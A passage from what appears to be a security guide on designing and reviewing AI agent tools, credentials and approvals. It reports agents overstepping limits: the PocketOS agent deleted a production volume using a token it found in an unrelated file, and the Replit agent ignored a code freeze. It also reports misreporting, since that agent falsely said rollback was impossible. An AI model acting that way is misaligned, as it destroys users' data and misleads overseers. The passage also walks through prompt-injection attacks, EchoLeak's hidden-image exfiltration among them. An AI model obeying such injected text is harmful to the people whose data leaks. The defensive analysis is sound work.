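Tools that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, like the retailer's `send_email` and `update_contact`. In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted one containing hostile instructions on a public repository whose owner also had private ones. When the owner asked his agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

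The agent only had to read an issue, read a private file and propose a change, all of which the server is meant to support. A reviewer could have checked and fuzzed each tool without finding anything to fix. The leak depended on the agent having access to private repositories while it was reading a stranger's text and could publish the result. A credential limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, however convincing the issue was.

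*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats chains of benign actions as a separate kind of failure and notes that the logs contain only legitimate-looking function calls. The risk probably grows as more tools can act on the world. Acharya and Gupta cite a survey in which the share of MCP tools that change something, rather than only read, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

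### An interface review in order

The retailer can work through its tools in the following order. The early steps remove tools and inputs, which leaves less to examine later.

1. List every tool the agent can call, including tools that came with a server and that nobody asked for. Record who wrote each one, where it runs, and the version of the server, client and SDK. Remove what the agent doesn't need, as Anthropic did with `git_init`. Save a copy of every description and argument list, and have the harness stop if one changes without approval. This won't catch changed code behind an unchanged description, so the retailer should also fix the version of any package it runs itself. A server that a vendor hosts can still change without the retailer knowing.

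2. Write down the type and range of every argument, and have the tool enforce them. A refund must be a positive number no greater than the customer paid. An order number must consist of digits. Then call the tool directly with zero, a negative amount, an enormous amount, an empty value and a very long one. A type alone is often too loose, since `target` in `git_diff` was text, and so was the attack.

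3. Wherever the permitted values are known, accept only those. This is an allowlist. It is easier to get right than a list of forbidden values, because the programmer doesn't have to think of every trick. Shi and colleagues describe a tool for converting web pages whose repair blocked private network addresses but still left ways around the check. If the retailer's agent only needs pages from two delivery companies, the tool can refuse every other site, including when one of those pages redirects to it. Database tools should pass values separately from the query text, so that a value can't alter the query.

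4. Convert every file path to its canonical form, the one true location that remains after the computer has followed all links and parent-folder steps. Compare that location with the permitted folder, and open the same location that the tool checked. Compare whole folder names too, because `/data/tickets-old` begins with the same letters as `/data/tickets` but is a different folder. The tester should try a link inside the permitted folder that points outside it.

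5. Call each server from another machine without a credential, and then with a credential for a different customer. Both calls should fail. A server on an employee's computer needs a test as well, because a hostile web page can sometimes reach it through the browser, a flaw that He and colleagues found in two of their records. The reviewer should also note any static credential stored with a server.

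6. Check what each tool returns. `find_orders` doesn't need to return a payment token or another customer's note, and whatever it leaves out can't leak or mislead the model. Mark the fields that outsiders can write, such as delivery notes and ticket text. If other software uses the output in a web page, a query or a command, that software has to check it again.

7. Look at the tools together. With 12 tools there are already 132 ordered pairs, so the reviewer should start by marking which tools read strangers' text, which read private data, and which send or publish something. Then trace the routes from the first two groups to the third. In the retailer's case, a hostile ticket could lead from `find_orders` to `send_email`. Prompt tests are worth their cost here, because testers can concentrate on a few routes, and the retailer can decide which capabilities one agent should have together.

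8. Log every function call with its full arguments, the result, the ticket that the agent was working on, and the reason for any refusal. He and colleagues recommend logging full arguments because attempts at injection show up in them. These logs will contain customers' data, so the retailer has to restrict who can read them, and it should keep passwords and keys out altogether. To test the logs, send a forbidden call and ask a colleague to find out from the log alone what happened.

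The retailer can turn every forbidden value that the reviewer tries by hand into an automated test, and rerun it whenever somebody updates a server or adds an argument. Adding a tool also requires another review of the tool combinations, even if the existing tools haven't changed.

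## Permission to read data: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In early 2025, it had no tool for sending email on its own, so a reviewer looking for tools that send data out might have approved it. Researchers at Aim Security still got private data out in the EchoLeak attack, using only the answers that Copilot displayed.

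### How the attack worked

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the mailbox, files and Teams chats that the employee can open, and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Anyone who can email the employee can therefore put text where Copilot may find it.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack:

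1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business instructions to its recipient. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't flag it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question. The email touches on many topics, so Copilot's search is likely to return it along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
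4. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but it misses this one because of how the model wrote it.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one of those sites is a Microsoft service that will fetch an outside address on request. The attacker's server receives that request, including the data in the address.

The employee doesn't have to click anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, the email also includes an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees at most a broken image.

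The attack could leak anything in the model's input, including the conversation so far and any data Copilot had retrieved. This was much less than the whole mailbox, but Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email again in later conversations.

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the advisory followed on June 11. GCVE's copy of the public record, *CVE-2025-32711*, lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so customers had nothing to update. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft told Aim that no customers were affected, and nobody has documented any harm, so the incident registry classifies EchoLeak as "demonstrated".

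### Which review would have broken the chain

A better injection filter might have caught the email, but not easily. Business email is full of instructions to its readers, and a filter strict enough to stop the attacker's email would probably block many genuine ones too. Ravia recommends protective software Aim developed, but he reports no tests of it.

Copilot was running on GPT-4 at the time, and newer models resist injected instructions far better. But an attacker can send the same email to everyone in a company. If 1,000 employees' assistants each retrieve it once, and the model follows its instructions 0.5% of the time, the attacker can expect data from about five of them.

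Narrower retrieval would have stopped the attack if it had excluded outside email when an employee asked about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user asks. EchoLeak then fails on most questions, because the hostile email never reaches the model. But by default Copilot can't use both a supplier's emails and the company's own plans to answer a question about a project, which is a large part of what people want it for. If the employee asks for both, the attack is possible again.

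Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them. This separates trusted from untrusted text only as far as the model follows that instruction. Spotlighting, one of the defences that adaptive attacks defeated, works in a similar way. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do, as in the CaMeL design described below, is a stronger separation.

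Blocking the outbound request would have stopped the leak even after the attack on the model had succeeded. Microsoft allowed requests only to sites approved by name, but one approved site would forward requests to any address. A reviewer therefore has to check whether each approved site can forward a request to an address the caller chooses. The retailer can test this without a model by displaying a fixed answer with an image address that leads through the approved site to a test server, then checking whether the server receives a request. The simplest policy is to load no images from addresses the model wrote.

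Reddy and Gujral's table of which defence stops which step also favours controls on outbound requests, but it is theoretical. They describe some entries as results of "our tests", although they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments.

The control has to cover the place the request comes from. In ShadowLeak, a related 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a crafted email made the agent send data from the user's inbox in a request to the attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might never show up in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes.

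Closing one attack route also leaves the others open. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, found in February 2024, in which an email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link that the user had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and about six months later Aim had a version that needed no click.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes another such flaw, CVE-2026-42824, reported in June 2026. The victim clicks a link to Copilot whose address contains instructions. Copilot can treat them as a request, search data the victim is allowed to read, and put the results into outbound requests. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for unusual connections to Bing's image service, so the flaw may again have let data out through images. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and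 there are no reports of anyone exploiting it. Three demonstrations in one product suggest that fixing each route as somebody finds it doesn't solve the underlying problem, though they don't show how often real attackers try this.

Microsoft managed most of these controls. Ravia says that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. A company that buys an assistant like Copilot mainly controls what its employees, and therefore the assistant, can read. The retailer builds its own agent, so it can review every step.

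### Retrieval limited to the user's permissions

Copilot searched only what the employee asking the question could open. Every enterprise assistant needs this rule, because otherwise a warehouse worker could ask for the directors' salaries and get them. But the rule didn't prevent EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read every document involved. The attacker wasn't entitled to read them, but the rule doesn't restrict whose instructions the model follows.

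The same rule protects the retailer's support agent much better, because the customer who makes the request also wrote any hostile text in it. If the agent can read only that customer's records, an attacker can use it to reach only their own.

Now suppose the retailer gives its supervisors an internal assistant that searches all tickets and order records. A supervisor asks what customers have complained about this week, and one of the tickets contains a hidden instruction. As in EchoLeak, a limit based on the user's permissions doesn't block access to any of the records, because the supervisor is allowed to read them all.

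To be safe, the assistant would have to use only data that both the supervisor and the author of every retrieved text may read. If the input included one customer's ticket, the assistant could use only that customer's records and public data. If it included tickets from two customers, the assistant could use almost nothing except public data, so it couldn't summarise the week's complaints. The retailer therefore has to protect the data another way, such as by controlling where the answer can go.

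Trimming permissions is still worthwhile because it limits the harm an attack can do. If a supervisor can open old payroll files that somebody shared with the whole company by mistake, so can the assistant, and a hostile ticket could expose them. ThaiCERT recommends reviewing data permissions for this reason.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to read a stranger's text, access private data, and send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warns that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines these three capabilities. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, and says that vendors usually responded by blocking the route used to send data out. A deployer can create the same combination by connecting tools from several sources, and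 no single vendor can then fix it.

The retailer's tool review already marks which tools read strangers' text, read private data or send data out. To turn Willison's warning into a design check, the retailer also has to list the ways data can leave without a tool, such as through links and images in displayed answers. If an agent has all three capabilities, the retailer should assume that a leak is possible.

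Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. C is broader than Willison's version because it also covers actions that do harm without leaking anything, such as deleting a file or issuing a refund.

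The supervisors' assistant has all three properties if its answers can load images. The retailer could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What supervisors lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Search only text written by staff | Answers about tickets |
| B | Give it tickets with no access to customer records, and remove personal details from them | Answers that need a customer's order history |
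| C | Show answers as plain text, with no images or links, and give it no tools that send or change anything | Working links, and actions taken from the chat |

The supervisors lose the least if C is removed, since they mainly want answers. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

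The most obvious objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. The customer support agent has to read tickets, look up orders, and send refunds and emails. A strict reading of the rule would require a person to approve every $48 refund. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the rule easily and that users may confirm a warning blindly.

Meta's own examples narrow a property instead of removing it. Its travel assistant reads the web and private data and can still make web requests, but only to addresses from trusted sources, not ones the agent made up. The retailer's limits on its email tool and database work the same way. But the retailer then has to judge whether the limits are narrow enough. For leaks, it can ask whether the person who wrote the text could receive anything they weren't already entitled to see.

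In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, his November 2025 post on Meta's rule, Willison objects that two properties, untrusted input and the ability to change state, can also be harmful without private data. Suppose the retailer has an agent that reads customers' questions and posts answers on its public help forum. It has no access to customer records, so it satisfies the rule, but a hostile question could make it post a link to a fake payment page under the retailer's name.

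An agent with B and C can do harm without an attacker, for instance by refunding the same order twice. A hostile ticket can lead an agent with A and B to give a supervisor a false summary. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. So an agent that passes the check still needs limits on what its tools can do.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

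CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is meant to let one agent have all three properties by restricting what untrusted text can influence. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and proposes an extension.

Suppose a supervisor asks the assistant to email Priya in logistics a summary of today's tickets about lost parcels. A planning model sees this request but none of the tickets, and writes a short program:

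```
tickets = find_tickets(topic="lost parcel", date="today")
summary = reader("Summarise these tickets", tickets)
send_email(to="priya@retailer.example", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The `reader` is a second model that reads the tickets but has no tools, so it can only return a value. An instruction hidden in a ticket can make the summary wrong, but it can't add a step that emails a stranger, because the planning model finished the program before any model read a ticket.

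Hostile text can still change the values the program uses. If the supervisor asks the assistant to write to the courier named in a ticket, the program has to take the address from the ticket, and an attacker can put their own address there. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. The retailer's policy could block sending customer data to any address that came from a ticket.

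This protection reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, the test framework described earlier. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs of the legitimate tasks (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. Some of these tasks require the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. A strict policy blocks these payments because it can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

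Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that a program for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading is generally enough to stop it. The labels and policies matter for the other 47. Garby and colleagues are promoting a rival system, and they tested only one of AgentDojo's four workplaces. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, repeat someone else's figure of a 67% completion rate for AgentDojo as a whole. They add that CaMeL needs about twice as many model calls as a single model and that each tool needs a policy that someone must maintain.

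The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data, and the second put a summary of it into a request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

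In a larger test, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted data to one another separately from instructions. With this extra step, the agents also completed fewer tasks, though the drop was only modest for the strongest models.

CaMeL probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak without an additional policy. The leak needed no unexpected tool call. A program that searches, summarises and displays the result would have been a correct plan, and the reading model, given both the hostile email and the internal documents, could have written the image address into its summary. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output. The retailer would have to treat displaying an answer as a tool call with its own policy.

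The support agent has a different problem, because the ticket it can't trust is also the request it has to carry out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of such designs, which struggle when untrusted text determines the steps. The retailer can partly avoid this by writing the program itself, with separate branches for a refund, a replacement and passing the ticket to a person. The reading model only chooses the branch. A hostile ticket could then get the customer a refund they aren't owed, up to the limit in the refund function, but it couldn't make the agent look up anyone else's orders.

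## Permission to change data: the deleted databases at PocketOS and Replit

EchoLeak required an attacker to misuse an agent's permission to read data. An agent that can also delete data can do serious harm without an attacker. The PocketOS incident is one of many such failures on record, and it is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company published detailed accounts.

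### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request, and Railway's software deleted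 the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent that Saturday helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

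Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that PocketOS's data had been recovered. Railway restored it within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane, according to the same article. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway says that PocketOS got all its data back and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

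PocketOS couldn't have counted on that. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted eleven days earlier, describes a Railway customer deleting the wrong production volume through the same `volumeDelete` request while trying to fix a fault. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning its holder can do anything. Abdelwahab says that a token can cover a whole account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, and that this one had the widest scope. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

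But a narrower token might not have saved the data. Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably those of live services, so even the narrowest suitable token would have covered the production environment, where the volume was. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which Railway offers to outside apps. So Crane seems to have been wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to one environment, but he may well have been right that he couldn't create one that could only change domains.

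### Replit's code freeze

Replit is an online platform where people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, its agent reportedly deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The user had told the agent about the freeze. HackerNoon's *An AI Model Wiped a Production Database* reports that the agent then wrongly claimed that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state.

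A user might have believed the agent and given up on data that was still recoverable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, found that agents often misreported damage or didn't report it. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. After a deletion, the deployer should therefore check the backups directly or ask the hosting company.

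### Fixing one part at a time

Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions on an old interface that lacked Railway's delayed deletion. Crane blames Cursor for guardrails that didn't work and Railway for its tokens, its backups and its lack of a confirmation step. Cooper and Crane both have an interest in who is blamed. We can compare their explanations by imagining that one part had been fixed and everything else had stayed the same.

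| The only change | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks before deleting anything | No deletion that day; the token is still in the file | No deletion that day; the agent can still write to production |
| The agent has no credential that can delete production data | Railway refuses the request | The database refuses the command |
| Deletions can be undone for 48 hours | An outage until somebody notices and restores the volume | The same, if the delay covers that kind of deletion |
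| A daily backup that the agent can't reach | An outage, and up to a day of lost data | The same |

Part of the case against the model is what it wrote afterwards. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the principles it had violated. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any action when asked, so the text is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive git commands, but deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so a model could have followed that rule and still deleted the database.

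Its other rule, never to guess, applied here, but the model didn't follow it. Crane says he was already using the industry's best model, so he couldn't have fixed this by buying a better one. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the model couldn't follow the user's instruction because the harness had dropped it from the model's input when shortening a long session.

Cursor's guardrails are another candidate. Many coding tools check the text of a command before running it, but Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such a filter failed because it couldn't determine what the command would do. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, won't stop a web request that deletes a disk on somebody else's server. A list of approved sites wouldn't have helped either if the staging work needed Railway, because Railway uses the same address for staging and production.

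Removing the agent's ability to delete production data would have prevented both losses, whatever the model did. If Replit's user had been able to withdraw the agent's write access until the freeze ended, the freeze wouldn't have depended on the agent remembering it.

Delayed deletion would have made PocketOS's weekend outage much shorter. It would also have helped antjanlaban, which suggests that the interface was dangerous for people too. Within a week, Railway had changed it so that volumes deleted through the API stay recoverable for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The change only covers the deletion of whole volumes, so an agent that can run database queries can still empty a table or overwrite every price in it.

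The model made a bad decision at PocketOS, but the credential and the backups are the parts a deployer can check directly. Failures also commonly have more than one cause. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and poor user review to 105, a total of 491 because the causes overlap. Like the incident registry, this collection of public complaints doesn't show how often agents fail.

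### How common long-lived credentials are

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, studied how MCP servers obtain their credentials. His team at Astrix, which sells credential management, collected 5,205 open-source repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README, which explains how to set up the software. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% of all servers used static ones, such as API keys, which typically work until somebody replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, and the model couldn't classify the other 26.4%.

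About 86% of the servers whose credential type the model identified used static credentials. The headline's server count is uncertain because Skverer says 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain real MCP servers. README files also describe how a server can be set up, and companies may run it differently. Still, Padilla's scan of 414 servers on the internet found a similarly low share with OAuth.

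The survey measured the type of credential and not how much it allows. A static key can be limited to reading one table, and an OAuth token can give access to everything. It is therefore good evidence that long-lived credentials are common, but it leaves open how many of them are as broad as the one at PocketOS. (That token didn't belong to an MCP server at all.)

Old keys persist partly because deployers have no alternative. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but many of the services that MCP servers connect to don't support it, so users have to supply an API key. The key often ends up in a configuration file. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a count of 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, of which 2,117 still worked.

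### Credentials for one task and one agent

A task-scoped credential allows only the actions and data that a task requires. A short-lived one expires soon after the task should be finished. Either could have protected PocketOS. The agent's request would have failed with a token that could only change domains. A token with full permissions that expired after an hour would also have been useless to the agent, provided that Crane had finished with the domains more than an hour before the agent found it.

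Expiry offers less protection when the agent needs credentials all day. The retailer's support agent always has a valid way to issue refunds, so the protection has to come from limiting what each credential allows. When Dana's ticket arrives, the retailer's software could issue a credential that expires after 15 minutes and only lets the agent read her orders and refund up to what she paid. A program separate from the agent has to issue it, because an agent that can create its own credentials can create a broader one.

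The agent should also have its own account, separate from that of the person who runs it. At PocketOS, Railway's software could not distinguish the agent's request from one from Crane. With separate accounts, an administrator can give the agent fewer permissions than its user, suspend it without locking the user out, and see in the logs which of them did what.

A separate account achieves little if the agent can read the user's files. Suppose the retailer's engineers use a coding agent on their laptops. It may log in as `coding-agent`, but if it can open a folder containing an engineer's administrator key, it can act as that engineer. The agent needs to run in a container or under an operating-system account that can't open that folder. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that can ask the user before an agent reads a sensitive file. It might have stopped PocketOS's agent from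 reading the token, though it couldn't have restored the deleted disk on Railway's servers.

Ganesan proposes keeping the keys away from the model. A separate program holds them in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent, within limits that a named person has approved. The limits specify which services and actions are allowed, when the permission expires, and which actions need fresh approval. Each key works for only one service, and the resulting access token is tied to that key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This would address the problem of keys left in files, including those that attackers steal from vendors. However, Ganesan hasn't built a full implementation, and the agent could still do damage within its approved limits.

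Railway already offers a simpler option in its MCP server, which gives an agent short-lived access to chosen projects through a fixed set of tools, without storing a token on the computer. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and if it can also run commands and finds an old token, it can bypass the server as Cursor did. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

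### How often human approval fails

Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to somebody's phone. That would probably have saved his database, if the person had read the message. Approval reduces expected harm to

$$p \times (1-c) \times H$$

where $p$ is the likelihood of a wrong action, $H$ is the reachable harm as before, and $c$ is the share of wrong actions that the approver catches. Few deployers have measured $c$.

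In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Each participant did three tasks, then said whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
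| An alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% |

These figures are generous because "unsure" counted as noticing. Interruptions helped most when the user could easily check the result. For a cover letter, the rate rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert, but for handling email it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some participants who missed the attack said the alerts made them trust the system more.

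Li and colleagues report their group sizes inconsistently, as three groups of about 100 people in one place and as groups of 183, 60 and 60 in another. They also count 85 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, which fits the percentages above only if those are shares of tasks, not people. Every scenario contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often participants would raise a false alarm. Participants also never had to approve or reject a specific action, and a supervisor who sees "Delete the production database?" has an easier job than someone looking for a subtle bias in a hiring recommendation.

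Results from a coding tool are closer to the retailer's situation, and they aren't much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's tests, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier, so an independent test would be useful.

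If $c$ is 13.6%, approval leaves 86% of the expected harm in place. The retailer could do better by dropping approvals for actions it can easily undo and keeping them for large refunds and permanent deletions. The request should describe the effect in words the approver can check quickly, for example "delete the live orders database, 61,000 orders, last changed one minute ago". Software has to produce that description from the database itself, because an agent that mistakes the live database for a staging copy will describe it as one.

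The retailer can also measure $c$. Over a month, it could mix 20 wrong requests, such as refunds for orders that arrived, into the supervisors' normal queue and have the harness discard each one after the supervisors decide. If the supervisors approve five, they miss about a quarter, although with so few requests the true rate could be from 9% to 49%.

### Tests that need no attacker

Zhong and colleagues tested agents on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. YoloFS showed the agents what each command had changed, and in eight tasks they noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, so these tests also need a script that checks the data afterwards, as in AgentDojo.

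The retailer can build similar tests for both its agents in a copy of its systems. In the first, an engineer asks the coding agent to "clear out the old test orders", which is ambiguous because the database contains both invented orders and real orders for a water test kit. The agent passes if it deletes only the invented orders or asks which ones the engineer means. In 50 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent had understood the task but gone beyond it. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code.

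To test how the agent handles a failed step, the tester can recreate the start of the PocketOS case by giving it a staging password that doesn't work. The agent passes if it stops and reports the problem. It fails if it looks for other credentials, even if it finds none, or if it deletes and rebuilds whatever it couldn't open. Its handling of support tickets needs the same kind of test. The tester can make the order lookup return an error and see whether the agent issues the refund anyway.

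Stale state means that the facts have changed since the agent read them. In a test, the agent looks up Dana's order, a script marks the kettle as refunded by a colleague, and the agent then issues a second refund. The retailer shouldn't expect the model to catch this. The database can give each order a version number that rises with every change, and the refund function can reject a request based on an older version. Instructions can also be lost when the harness shortens the session. To test for that, an engineer announces a code freeze, works with the agent until the session has been shortened, and then asks for a fix that would require changing the live system.

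When an agent can reach a production credential, the tester first uses the agent's own account to search every file and setting it can read, and works out what each credential found there could delete. Removing those credentials takes less work than studying what the agent does with them. The tester can then leave a decoy token in an unrelated file, connected to a fake server that only records requests, and repeat the broken-password test. The logs will show whether the agent opened the file and whether it used the token. A few runs in which the agent ignores the decoy do not justify restoring the real tokens.

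Finally, the retailer should restore a backup. Using the agent's credentials on the test copy, the tester tries to delete the database and then its backups. The attempt to delete the backups has to fail. Then somebody who didn't set up the backups restores the latest one to an empty system, without the agent's help, and records how long it takes and how many recent orders are missing. On the day after the deletion at PocketOS, recovery had taken more than 30 hours and three months of bookings were missing. The retailer should also ask its hosting company in writing whether data deleted through the API can be recovered, and for how long.

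## Vendor assurance: the Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches

PocketOS had left its broad token in one of its own files. Companies also give tokens to vendors, whose computers they can't search. In August 2025, an attacker used tokens stolen from Salesloft, the company behind the chat agent Drift, to copy its customers' data.

### How the Drift tokens opened Salesforce

Companies put Drift, a tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, on their websites to chat with visitors. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of clients, sales and support cases. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let Drift access a customer's Salesforce records without a password.

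According to the security notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on March 22, 2025. The attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and looked for secrets, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. The news site CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account.

From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the report from Google's threat-intelligence group, concludes that the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen text for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Salesforce answered the attacker's requests because they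 carried valid tokens. The attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or manipulate Drift's language model.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In a later article in September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 organisations had confirmed an impact. The number that lost data is unknown, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some affected organisations may not have confirmed it publicly.

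Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, published the most detailed account by a Drift customer. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account late on August 12 and spent several days counting records and studying how the support team worked. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The retailer's ticket queue probably contains sensitive data too, because some customers will include a password or card number without being asked.

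Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare didn't hear about the breach until August 23. Salesloft first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens from Drift Email to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. A customer who trusted Salesloft's first statement would have left its other Drift tokens in place for eight more days.

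### Why some Drift customers lost less

The attacker also tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, a company that sells login software. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempts failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This account benefits Okta, but it is plausible because Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses, and the attacker's requests came from elsewhere.

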